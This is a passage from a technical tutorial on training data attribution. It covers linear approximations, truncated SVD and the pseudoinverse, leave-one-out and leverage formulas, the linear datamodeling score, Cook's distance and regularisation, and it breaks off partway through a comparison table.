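# Training data attribution through linear approximation and truncated SVD

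## What training data attribution asks, and the linear algebra it uses

Training data attribution is the task of estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output of a trained model. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model fits a collection of examples. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and their final values don't show how each example changed them. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) motivates attribution by noting that many datasets come from the web, have labels from rules of thumb or crowd workers, and are too large for people to curate carefully. When a model trained on such data makes a mistake, its developers want to find the examples that contributed to it.

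One family of attribution methods replaces the model with a linear one. Training then becomes a least-squares problem, which can be solved with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factoring a matrix.

### The counterfactual question

The *query* is the test input or output that someone wants to trace to the training data. The counterfactual question for each training example is how the model's output on the query would differ if the model had been trained without that example. The *leave-one-out effect* is the model's output on the query minus its output after retraining without the example. An *influence score* is the number a method assigns to one example for one query, usually as an estimate of that effect.

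A positive score means that the example raised the measured output. If that output is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse, a positive score means that the example made the prediction worse. Sign conventions vary in the literature. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the sign of the intervention's effect, so an example that supports an output has a negative influence when the intervention is to remove it.

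"Counterfactual" here means a comparison between models trained with and without some of the data. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on attribution for image generators, uses the word this way and makes no claim about a causal model of the individual case. A counterfactual question must also specify what to measure on the query, what to do to the example and how to train afterwards. Li and colleagues computed exact answers for a small classifier under different choices. Measuring the loss on the query ranked the training examples significantly differently from measuring the logit (the classifier's raw score for a class), so two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

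### Why not simply retrain

The direct way to answer the question is to remove an example, retrain and compare the results. For n examples this takes n + 1 training runs. One run per dataset is rarely enough, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on identical data produce different models.

*LoRIF* (2026) shows how many training runs a careful check requires. The experiment used GPT2-small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, and tested the removal of just 50 of its 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. Covering all 1,024 sequences in the same way would take 51,250 runs.

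Groups of examples are harder to handle because there are so many possible groups. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the usual approach, which treats the effect of a group as the sum of its members' scores. The most influential group of size M then consists of the M examples with the highest scores. However, a sum ignores interactions between examples. If a training set contains two copies of the same sentence, removing either copy alone may change almost nothing while removing both changes a lot. The sum of the two leave-one-out effects would then underestimate the effect of removing both.

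### Data weights

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use a notation that turns the question into one about an ordinary function. Give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 keeps the example and a weight of 0 removes it. The list of all n weights, w, then describes a dataset. Let f(w) be the number obtained by training on the dataset w and measuring the resulting model's output on the query. The leave-one-out effect of example i is

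f(1, …, 1) − f(1, …, 0, …, 1),

with the 0 in position i.

For linear regression, f(w) has a closed formula, but in nearly every other case, each evaluation of f requires training a model. Attribution in this framing is the search for a function that approximates f and takes little compute to evaluate. The weights can also take values between 0 and 1, so we can use calculus to find how fast f changes as an example's weight starts to fall.

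Randomness in training limits how accurate any approximation can be. Ilyas and Engstrom explain that the expected squared error of a prediction is the squared gap between the prediction and the average of f(w) over training runs, plus the variance of f(w) around that average. No attribution method can reduce the variance, because the data did not cause it. Fixing the starting parameters and the order of the examples removes this variance, but attribution then concerns one particular model instead of the average model that a training procedure yields.

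### Two linear approximations

Attribution by linear approximation relies on two separate assumptions, and it is easy to run them together.

**Linearity in the parameters** concerns the model's output. Write θ for the parameters, h(θ) for the output on the query and θ₀ for some reference setting of the parameters. The gradient ∇h(θ₀) is the list of slopes, one per parameter, that give how fast the output rises as each parameter rises. The approximation is

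h(θ) ≈ h(θ₀) + ∇h(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

The linear term multiplies each parameter's change by its slope and adds up the results. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, bound the approximation error by L‖θ − θ₀‖², where L limits how quickly the gradient can change, so doubling the distance from θ₀ quadruples the bound.

**Linearity in the data weights** concerns the retrained output. Let τᵢ be the slope of f with respect to wᵢ when all weights equal 1. The approximation is

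f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σᵢ τᵢ(wᵢ − 1).

Setting wᵢ to 0 lowers the prediction by τᵢ, so τᵢ serves as an influence score. Removing several examples lowers the prediction by the sum of their scores. A function that predicts retrained outputs by adding up one score per example is a *linear surrogate*. It can work only if f is smooth enough. Ilyas and Engstrom say that, for small ε, raising a weight by 2ε should move the output about twice as far as raising it by ε.

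A model's output can be linear in its parameters but not in the weights on its training examples. Take a model with a single parameter θ that outputs θ for every query, and fit it by weighted least squares to the labels 1, 3, 5 and 11. The output is exactly linear in θ, but training sets θ to the weighted mean of the labels, Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, which is not linear in w. With all weights equal to 1, the output is 5 and the slopes are τᵢ = (yᵢ − 5)/4, or −1, −0.5, 0 and 1.5. If the last example is removed, the surrogate predicts an output of 3.5, but the retrained model gives 3. In this model the predicted change always equals the true change times the fraction of data kept, so the error is negligible when one example in a thousand is removed and large when half the data is removed.

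The reverse also happens. Suppose the model outputs θ³, and training sets θ so that this output equals the sum of the kept labels. Then f(w) = Σwᵢyᵢ, which is exactly linear in the weights, while the output is strongly nonlinear in θ. Removing the label 11 lowers the output from 20 to 9, but the tangent line at the old parameter value gives about 6 at the new one.

Li and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately on a logistic regression classifier for small images of clothing. To isolate the error from the parameters, they moved the model by one gradient step and compared the true change in its output with the first-order estimate. As the step grew, the two rankings of training examples agreed less for the loss, but agreement stayed high for the logit, which is linear in that model's parameters. To isolate the error from the weights, they gave an example extra weight, refitted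 the model and compared the result with the slope-based estimate. Agreement fell as the extra weight grew.

Most methods in this family use both approximations. Linearity in the parameters lets them calculate how training would respond to a change in the data, and linearity in the example weights lets them summarize that response as one score per example.

### Least squares, the SVD and the pseudoinverse

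Once the model is linear in its parameters, fitting it is a problem in linear algebra. Take the gradient of the model's output at each of the n training examples and stack these gradients as the rows of a matrix G, with one column per parameter. In linear regression, where the prediction is xᵀθ, the gradient of the output is the input x itself, and G is simply the table of inputs. For a linearised network, let b be the list of errors to correct: each training target minus the model's output at θ₀. A parameter step d changes the training outputs by Gd, and training with squared error means choosing d to

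minimise ‖Gd − b‖²,

the sum of the squared errors left over. Petersen and Zech derive this reduction in full for networks linearised at their initial parameters.

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, in which case infinitely many steps d fit equally well. The *minimum-norm solution* is the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose one training example has gradient row (3, 4) and an error of 25 to correct, so that 3d₁ + 4d₂ = 25. The steps (7, 1), (−1, 7) and (3, 4) all satisfy the equation, with sums of squares 50, 50 and 25. The minimum-norm solution is (3, 4), which points along the gradient row.

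The minimum-norm solution is always a combination of the training rows. Any step d splits into a part built from the training rows and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part adds length without changing Gd, so the minimum-norm solution has none. Petersen and Zech prove this result and show that the solution is unique. The result is useful for attribution because a combination of training rows has a coefficient for every training example. Petersen and Zech also show that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, converges to the minimum-norm solution of a linear least-squares problem if it starts from zero with a small enough step size. Choosing the minimum-norm solution therefore matches what training does for a linear model trained this way.

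The SVD gives this solution explicitly. Any matrix factors as

G = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

where r is the rank of G (the number of linearly independent rows). The *singular values* σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ are positive numbers, and their squares are the non-zero eigenvalues of GᵀG. The *singular directions* u₁, …, uᵣ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are v₁, …, vᵣ. Each vⱼ is a direction in parameter space and each uⱼ is a pattern across the training examples. A step of length 1 along vⱼ changes the training outputs by σⱼuⱼ. A large singular value thus marks a direction in which a small parameter change has a big effect on the training outputs. *Truncated SVD* keeps only the k largest singular values, with their directions, and drops the rest of the sum.

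The *pseudoinverse* of G reverses the roles of the two sets of directions and inverts the singular values:

G⁺ = (1/σ₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + … + (1/σᵣ)vᵣuᵣᵀ.

The minimum-norm solution is d = G⁺b. To compute it, we find how much of b lies along each pattern uⱼ, divide by σⱼ, and move that far along vⱼ. In the example with the row (3, 4), the only singular value is 5 and v₁ is (0.6, 0.8). Dividing 25 by 5 gives a move of length 5 along v₁, which is (3, 4) again. Dividing by a tiny σⱼ turns a small error in b into a large error in d, and truncation and damping are used to limit this.

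### The linear datamodeling score

Influence scores are predictions about retraining, so we check them by retraining. Park and colleagues introduced the most common check, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), in *TRAK* (2023), a paper on an attribution method of the same name. LDS removes many examples at a time, so the amount of retraining it needs does not grow with the number of examples whose scores are being tested. The procedure has five steps.

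1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, all of the same size. *dattri* (2024), which describes a software library for attribution, uses 50 subsets that each hold half the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets.
2. Train a model on each subset S, preferably several times with different random seeds, and average the measured output on the query. Call this average F(S).
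3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it: P(S) = Σ τᵢ over all i in S.
4. Rank the subsets by F and again by P, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's rank correlation). It is 1 if the orders agree completely, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many queries, reusing the trained models, and average the correlations.

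Step 3 omits the constant term of the linear surrogate, which is the same for every subset and so cannot affect the ranks. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines F(S) as the expected output over training randomness, which step 2 only estimates by averaging over a few seeds. The remaining noise changes the ranks and tends to lower the score, even for a method whose predictions are perfect.

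The use of ranks has another consequence, visible in the four-label model from above. It has six subsets of two examples:

| Labels kept | Output after retraining | Sum of scores | Output predicted by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1, 5 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 3, 5 | 4 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1, 11 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 3, 11 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 5, 11 | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The predictions are in the right order, so the LDS is 1, but each predicted change from the original output of 5 is half its true size. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a rank correlation stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions, so it doesn't measure whether their magnitude is correct.

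## Exact attribution in linear regression

In linear regression, we can calculate the leave-one-out effect of every example exactly from a single fit. The same formulas are approximate when an attribution method replaces a neural network with a linear model.

Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row xᵢ per example and one column per parameter, and let y be the list of labels. X is the gradient matrix G of the model's outputs, and if the parameters start at zero, the errors to correct are the labels. The minimum-norm least-squares fit is therefore θ̂ = X⁺y. *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction* (Shen, Song et al., 2023) proves that this holds for X of any rank.

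### The prediction as a weighted sum of labels

The prediction for a query x is f(x) = xᵀθ̂ = xᵀX⁺y. Everything in front of y is a list of n numbers, one per training example, so

f(x) = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ, where a = (X⁺)ᵀx = X(XᵀX)⁺x.

The last form uses the identity X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ. The coefficients depend on the training inputs and the query but not on the labels. If we raise yᵢ by 1 and refit, the prediction rises by exactly aᵢ. We call aᵢyᵢ the *share* of example i. The shares add up to the prediction.

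The same coefficients solve a problem that involves no labels. Suppose we want to rebuild the query's row by adding up multiples of the training rows, so that c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ comes as close as possible to x. In matrix form, we choose c to

minimise ‖Xᵀc − x‖².

The minimum-norm solution is (Xᵀ)⁺x. Since (Xᵀ)⁺ = (X⁺)ᵀ, this equals (X⁺)ᵀx, which is a. The aᵢ are therefore the *reconstruction coefficients*. Linear regression in effect reconstructs the query from the training inputs and then combines the training labels using the same coefficients.

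When there are more examples than parameters, many different combinations rebuild the query equally well, and the minimum-norm rule picks one of them. It gives identical rows identical coefficients, for instance, because splitting a total evenly gives the smallest sum of squares. In terms of the SVD,

a = (v₁ᵀx/σ₁)u₁ + … + (vᵣᵀx/σᵣ)uᵣ,

so small singular values can make the coefficients large and unstable, a problem for the next section.

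A small example will serve for the rest of this section. The training set has two examples and the model has three parameters:

- Example A has input (1, 0, 0) and label 1.
- Example B has input (1, 1, 0) and label 3.

The query is (0, 1, 1). Subtracting A's row from B's gives (0, 1, 0), the closest combination of the two rows to the query, so a = (−1, 1). The prediction is −1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 2, with shares of −1 for A and 3 for B. Fitting the parameters directly gives θ̂ = (1, 2, 0), which also predicts 2.

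The reconstruction misses the query's third entry. In general, the query splits into a part inside the span of the training rows (the set of all their combinations) and a part perpendicular to every training row. The minimum-norm θ̂ lies in the span, so the perpendicular part adds nothing to the prediction that would need attributing. Gradient descent never moves the parameters perpendicular to all the training rows. If the third parameter had started at 7 instead of 0, training would have left it at 7 and the prediction would have been 9. Those 7 units would have come from the starting parameters, not from any training example.

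### The effect of removing an example

Let f₋ᵢ be the minimum-norm fit to all the examples except i. The *left-out residual* yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is the error that this fit makes on the example it has not seen. The leave-one-out effect on any query x is the left-out residual times the reconstruction coefficient:

f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = aᵢ(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)).

To prove this, suppose we keep example i in the training set but change its label from yᵢ to f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), the prediction of the model trained without it. The parameters of f₋ᵢ already minimise the squared error on the other examples, and their error on example i is now zero, so no other parameters can fit the altered training set better. They also lie in the span of the training rows, and the minimum-norm solution is the only least-squares solution that does. Fitting the altered training set therefore gives f₋ᵢ.

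The inputs have not changed, so the reconstruction coefficients haven't either. This means f₋ᵢ(x) is the same weighted sum of labels as f(x), but with yᵢ replaced by f₋ᵢ(xᵢ). Subtracting it from f(x) cancels every term except the one for example i, which leaves the formula above.

An example thus has a large effect on a query only if the reconstruction of the query uses the example heavily and the other examples predict its label badly. If the other examples predict its label perfectly, the example has no effect on any query, however similar the two are.

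The formula still contains f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), which seems to require a separate fit for each example. To avoid those fits, take the training input xᵢ as the query. Its own reconstruction coefficient is

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁺xᵢ,

which statisticians call the *leverage* of example i. It is the amount by which the model's prediction at xᵢ rises when yᵢ rises by 1, and it lies between 0 and 1. With xᵢ as the query, the formula becomes f(xᵢ) − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = hᵢ(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)). Let eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be the ordinary training residual. Rearranging gives

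eᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)).

The training residual is smaller than the left-out residual because the example has pulled the fit towards its own label. If hᵢ is below 1, we can divide by 1 − hᵢ and obtain

f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = aᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

Every term on the right comes from the single fit to all the data. When there are more examples than parameters and the columns of X are linearly independent, the leverages sum to the number of parameters p, as Shen and colleagues recall, so the average leverage is p/n. With a thousand examples per parameter, the average is 0.001, and dividing by 1 − hᵢ hardly matters for a typical example, though it can matter a great deal for an unusual one.

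This formula applies to the model from the previous section, which outputs the same number θ for every query. Each of its four inputs is 1, so every coefficient and every leverage is 1/4. The label 11 has a residual of 6, which gives a leave-one-out effect of (1/4 × 6) / (3/4) = 2. Retraining without that example confirms this, since θ falls from 5 to 3.

### When the model fits every label exactly

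The division fails when example i has leverage 1, which happens exactly when xᵢ is not a linear combination of the other training rows. The model can then match yᵢ without changing its fit to the other examples, so the residual eᵢ is 0 and the formula gives 0/0. If all the training rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, every leverage is 1 and the model *interpolates* the data, meaning that every residual is 0.

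In this regime, we can obtain the left-out residual from the n × n matrix K = XXᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of xᵢ and xⱼ. K is invertible when the rows are independent, and the minimum-norm fit is then a combination of training rows with coefficients K⁻¹y:

θ̂ = Xᵀ(K⁻¹y).

These coefficients rebuild the parameters, while a = K⁻¹Xx rebuilds the query. Now change the label of example i to f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) again. The new fit is f₋ᵢ, whose parameters are a combination of the other rows alone, so the coefficient on xᵢ must be zero. Changing one label by some amount changes the i-th entry of K⁻¹y by that amount times [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ. Therefore

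[K⁻¹y]ᵢ − [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)) = 0,

and the left-out residual is

yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

Multiplying this residual by aᵢ gives the leave-one-out effect on the query. Shen and colleagues derive the same residual differently. They note that Hastie and colleagues had already derived it from a formula for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters.

For examples A and B, K has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the inverse by the labels (1, 3) gives (−1, 2). Dividing each entry by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse gives the left-out residuals, −1/2 = −0.5 for A and 2/1 = 2 for B. Multiplying these by the matching entries of a = (−1, 1) gives leave-one-out effects of 0.5 for A and 2 for B.

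These numbers can be checked with a geometric result from the same paper. Under interpolation, the parameters fitted without some of the examples are the perpendicular projection of the full parameters onto the span of the remaining rows. Without A, the only remaining row is (1, 1, 0), and projecting (1, 2, 0) onto it gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), so the prediction for the query falls by 0.5, from 2 to 1.5. Without B, the projection onto (1, 0, 0) is (1, 0, 0), and the prediction falls from 2 to 0. The projection also works when several examples are removed.

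These results rely on the minimum-norm fit both before and after the removal. If training could choose any perfect fit, two models could differ because of that choice and not because of the missing example. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution* (2020) gives a reason to prefer the minimum-norm fit (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means training by minimising the average loss). Among all pairs of interpolating fits with and without one example, the minimum-norm pair has the smallest upper bound on the distance between their parameters. This does not show that the distance itself is always the smallest possible.

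### Reducing an example's weight slightly

Most attribution methods for neural networks start from τᵢ, the slope of the output with respect to the weight wᵢ. In linear regression we can compare it with the exact effect. Assume for now that XᵀX is invertible. The weighted least-squares fit satisfies

w₁x₁(y₁ − x₁ᵀθ) + … + wₙxₙ(yₙ − xₙᵀθ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to wᵢ, with all the weights at 1, gives xᵢeᵢ − XᵀX(dθ/dwᵢ) = 0. The parameters therefore change at the rate (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ, and the prediction at x changes at the rate

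τᵢ = aᵢeᵢ.

This is the *infinitesimal influence*. It is the leave-one-out effect without the division by 1 − hᵢ, so it has the right sign but is too small in magnitude when the leverage is positive and the effect is not zero. In the four-label model, it is 1.5 for the label 11, three quarters of the true effect of 2.

The exact prediction at intermediate weights shows where the rest of the effect comes from. Lowering the weight of example i from 1 to w lowers the prediction by

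aᵢeᵢ(1 − w) / (1 − (1 − w)hᵢ).

If the leverage is 0.99, halving the example's weight lowers the prediction by about 0.99 × aᵢeᵢ, while removing the example lowers it by 100 × aᵢeᵢ. About 99% of the change happens in the second half of the removal, and nearly all of that happens just before the weight reaches zero, so the slope at full weight doesn't capture it.

Under interpolation, the prediction can change only when wᵢ reaches exactly zero. As long as wᵢ is positive, even at 0.001, the model must match yᵢ exactly to bring the weighted training error to zero, so the set of perfect fits and its minimum-norm member stay the same. When wᵢ is zero, the model no longer has to match yᵢ. The infinitesimal influence is therefore zero for every example and every query, even though removing an example may change the prediction a lot.

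### Three meanings of influence

People may mean any of three quantities when they speak of an example's influence on a prediction. The two-example model separates them:

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Label yᵢ | 1 | 3 |
| Reconstruction coefficient aᵢ | −1 | 1 |
| Share aᵢyᵢ | −1 | 3 |
| Left-out residual | −0.5 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.5 | 2 |
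| Infinitesimal influence aᵢeᵢ | 0 | 0 |

Example A has a negative share but a positive leave-one-out effect because the two measure different changes to the training set. The share is the drop in the prediction if we keep A's input and set its label to 0. The model must then output 0 at (1, 0, 0) and 3 at (1, 1, 0), which requires θ = (0, 3, 0), and the prediction rises from 2 to 3. If we instead remove A, B constrains only the sum of the first two parameters. The minimum-norm fit splits B's label evenly between them, and the prediction falls to 1.5.

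Shares sum to the prediction, but leave-one-out effects generally do not. Here the leave-one-out effects sum to 2.5, while removing both examples lowers the prediction by only 2, to 0. If the training set held a second copy of B, each copy would have a share of 1.5 but a leave-one-out effect of 0.

Shares depend on where zero is on the label scale. In the four-label model, adding 10 to every label adds 2.5 to every share but does not change the leave-one-out effects or the infinitesimal influences. We should therefore not read a share of 2.75 for the label 11 as an estimate of its leave-one-out effect.

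*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses shares for attribution in ridge regression. With a penalty of strength λ, the coefficients become aᵢ = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ, where I is the identity matrix, and the prediction is still the sum of the shares aᵢyᵢ. In the paper's example, the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and all training inputs lie on the first axis except one, which is (0, c). For a query (0, t), that example's share is tc²/(c² + λ) and every other share is 0, so that example accounts for the whole prediction.

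Removing the example would leave no information about the second axis and reduce the prediction to 0, so the share and the leave-one-out effect are equal here. The infinitesimal influence is λ/(c² + λ) times the leave-one-out effect, or about 1% of it when c = 1 and λ = 0.01. The ridge penalty keeps every leverage below 1, so the formula with 1 − hᵢ also works when there are more parameters than examples. However, the infinitesimal influence is far too small when the penalty is weak.

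### Regression diagnostics

Statisticians derived the leave-one-out formulas to find data points that distort a regression. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg explain that a few cases can strongly affect a least-squares fit. The fit may then reflect the peculiarities of those cases more accurately than the overall relationships between the variables.

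Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, addressed a practical difficulty. Analysts had two numbers for each data point, a residual adjusted for its standard error and a measure of leverage, and no rule for combining them. Cook proposed measuring how far the fitted parameters move when a point is deleted:

Dᵢ = ‖X(θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ)‖² / (ps²),

where θ̂₋ᵢ is the fit without point i and s² is the estimated variance of the noise in the labels. The numerator is the sum of the squared leave-one-out effects on all the training inputs, so *Cook's distance*, as it is now called, summarises one example's influence on many queries. With the formula for deletion it simplifies to

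Dᵢ = (tᵢ²/p) × hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ),

where tᵢ = eᵢ / (s√(1 − hᵢ)) is the *studentised residual*, the residual divided by its estimated standard error. No refitting is necessary.

Cook illustrated the formula with four hypothetical points that have studentised residuals of 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. Each gives pDᵢ = 9. With 3 parameters and 27 observations, deleting any one of them would move the estimate to the edge of its 95% confidence region. A point with an unremarkable residual and high leverage can therefore influence the estimate as much as an obvious outlier.

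Cook also applied the measure to the Longley data, which relate employment in the years 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1956 had the largest studentised residual, 1.83, and 1962 had the highest leverage. Cook's distance was largest for 1951, whose residual and leverage were both fairly large, though neither was the largest. Deleting that year would move the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region. Cook observed that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

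A version of the measure for a single query z is closer still to training data attribution. It is the squared leave-one-out effect divided by the estimated variance of the prediction:

Dᵢ(z) = (f(z) − f₋ᵢ(z))² / (s² zᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹z).

Cook showed that Dᵢ(z) is never larger than pDᵢ, the value it takes when the query is the deleted point itself. So if deleting an example changes the prediction at its own input by only a small fraction of that prediction's standard error, the same is true at every other input. Cook assumes more observations than parameters and warns that the measure is essentially undefined for a point with leverage 1, because the remaining points no longer determine all the parameters. Under interpolation, every training example has leverage 1.

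*Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) describes attempts to give such diagnostics a more general basis using the *influence curve*, which measures how a statistic responds when an infinitesimal amount of probability moves to one data point. Cook (1986) doubted that this helped. An analyst must construct the curve, choose one of its many finite-sample versions and choose a way to measure its size, and Cook thought this process obscured the problem even in ordinary linear regression. The infinitesimal influence aᵢeᵢ and the exact effect aᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) correspond, up to constant factors, to two of those versions. Under interpolation, the choice between them determines whether a point has any influence.

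### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the probability pᵢ that example i belongs to a class by applying an S-shaped function to the linear score xᵢᵀθ. Its fit has no closed formula, but we can approximate the effect of deleting an example with one *Newton step*. This step replaces the loss on the remaining examples with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current parameters, then moves to the minimum of that quadratic. In linear regression the loss is already quadratic, so one step from θ̂ gives the exact leave-one-out fit.

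In logistic regression, the step gives an approximate leave-one-out effect on the score of a query x:

xᵀH⁻¹xᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

Here yᵢ is 0 or 1, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The expression has the same form as the one for linear regression, with H in place of XᵀX and a leverage that depends on how uncertain the model is about the example. Pregibon observed in 1981 that this approximation is remarkably accurate, according to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025). The approximation's error comes from changes in the curvature as the parameters move. The infinitesimal influence also ignores the curvature removed with the deleted example, so it lacks the factor of 1/(1 − hᵢ).

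Rubinstein and Hopkins restore the factor for each example and call the result a rescaled influence function. In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression to tell trucks from automobiles on 9,600 images, each represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. They added a test image with the wrong label to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the model's score for that same image. The infinitesimal estimates tended to be too small, while the rescaled ones were much closer to the effects measured by refitting. This case is hard for the infinitesimal estimate because the query is identical to the removed example, so that example's leverage matters directly.

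They also varied the amount of data, using film reviews with 512 features each. The two estimates were similar when reviews far outnumbered features. As the number of reviews fell, the infinitesimal estimate became less accurate, while the rescaled one remained accurate. On a set of dog and fish images with 1,800 examples and 2,048 features, the infinitesimal estimate was accurate only under strong regularisation. These experiments removed groups of examples and added up the individual estimates, so they do not isolate the error for a single removal, but the pattern matches the leverage formula's prediction.

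## Ill-conditioning and regularisation

The formula for the reconstruction coefficients divides by each singular value, so small singular values make the coefficients unstable. A matrix with this problem is *ill-conditioned*. *Regularisation* changes the least-squares problem so that small singular values affect the solution less. This makes the solution more stable, but it is now the solution to a slightly different problem, so someone has to decide how much to regularise.

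### Two near-duplicate examples

If two training examples have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) and the query is (1, 0.1), their coefficients must add up to 1 to match the query's first entry. Only the second example has a non-zero second entry, so its coefficient a₂ must satisfy 0.01 × a₂ = 0.1. The exact coefficients are therefore −9 and 10.

If the query changes to (1, 0.11), the coefficients become −10 and 11. This change of 0.01 in one entry changes each coefficient by 1, while their sum stays at 1.

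Errors in the training rows have similar effects. If the second row were (1, 0.02), the coefficients for the original query would be −4 and 5, and if it were (1, 0.001), they would be −99 and 100. Their magnitudes grow without limit as the two rows approach each other. When the rows coincide, the minimum-norm solution jumps to 0.5 and 0.5, because no combination of the rows can then produce the query's second entry.

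The SVD shows where the instability comes from. The singular values are about 1.414 and 0.00707. The pattern u₁ has nearly equal entries, so it affects the sum of the two coefficients. The entries of u₂ are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, so it affects their difference. The formula divides the first term by 1.414 and the second by 0.00707, so the second term is multiplied by about 141.

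The *condition number* is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one, here about 200. For a query in the span of the training rows, a relative error in the query can grow by at most this factor in the coefficients. Moving the query from (1, 0.1) to (1, 0.11), a change of about 1%, changed the coefficients by about 10%, well within the bound. The query (1, 0.005) is a worst case. Its coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, and moving it to (1, 0.015) makes them −0.5 and 1.5, so a 1% change in the query produces a 200% change in the coefficients. Methods that invert GᵀG work with a matrix whose condition number is the square of this one, about 40,000.

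The model also amplifies label errors. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₂, so that the correct labels are 1 and 1.02 and the correct prediction is 1.2. The model predicts −9y₁ + 10y₂, so an error of 0.1 in the second label changes the prediction by 1. If both labels have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(81 + 100), or about 1.35.

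The coefficients −9 and 10 are correct if we train this linear regression to convergence, since raising the first label by 1 then lowers the prediction by 9. They are misleading if the gradients are only approximate, for example because they were compressed to save memory. They are also misleading if training stopped before the model had fitted the weak direction, because the model then never had these coefficients.

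When training examples are near-duplicates, the data determine the sum of their coefficients much better than the individual coefficients. Scores of −9 and 10 for two such examples suggest that one opposes the prediction and the other supports it, although the examples are almost the same. Regularisation divides the total more evenly because it penalises large coefficients, so an even split is not evidence that the examples contributed equally. If a training set contains fifty slightly different copies of a news story, the sum of their coefficients is more reliable than any single coefficient.

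### Filter factors

Many regularisers leave the singular directions alone and multiply each term of the solution by a *filter factor* φⱼ between 0 and 1:

a = φ₁(v₁ᵀx/σ₁)u₁ + … + φᵣ(vᵣᵀx/σᵣ)uᵣ.

The same factors multiply the terms of the fitted parameters.

**Truncation** sets φⱼ to 1 for the k largest singular values and to 0 for the rest. It gives the exact solution for a matrix with only k singular directions.

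**Damping**, the same operation as the ridge penalty, adds a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue of XᵀX before inversion. The eigenvalues are σⱼ², so 1/σⱼ² becomes 1/(σⱼ² + λ), and the filter factor is

φⱼ = σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + λ).

The factor is close to 1 when σⱼ² is much larger than λ, exactly ½ when they are equal, and close to σⱼ²/λ when σⱼ² is much smaller.

**Early stopping** ends gradient descent before it converges. Start the parameters at zero and take steps of size η on half the squared error. Along vⱼ, each step closes a fraction ησⱼ² of the remaining distance to the least-squares solution. The distance therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ησⱼ² at every step, and after t steps the filter factor is

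φⱼ = 1 − (1 − ησⱼ²)ᵗ.

The factors φⱼ all lie between 0 and 1 at every step only if ησ₁² is at most 1. In a weak direction, φⱼ is about tησⱼ², which matches damping with λ = 1/(ηt), so training for twice as long has roughly the same effect as halving the damping.

*Faster SVD-Truncated Regularized Least-Squares* (Boutsidis and Magdon-Ismail, 2014) describes truncation as a special case of damping in which each direction has its own constant. The constant is zero for the first k directions and infinite for the others.

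In the example with near-duplicates, all three methods remove most of the instability. The damping is 0.01, and gradient descent takes t = 250 steps of size η = 0.4, so that 1/(ηt) is also 0.01.

| Method | Coefficients for (1, 0.1) | Coefficients for (1, 0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | −9, 10 | −10, 11 |
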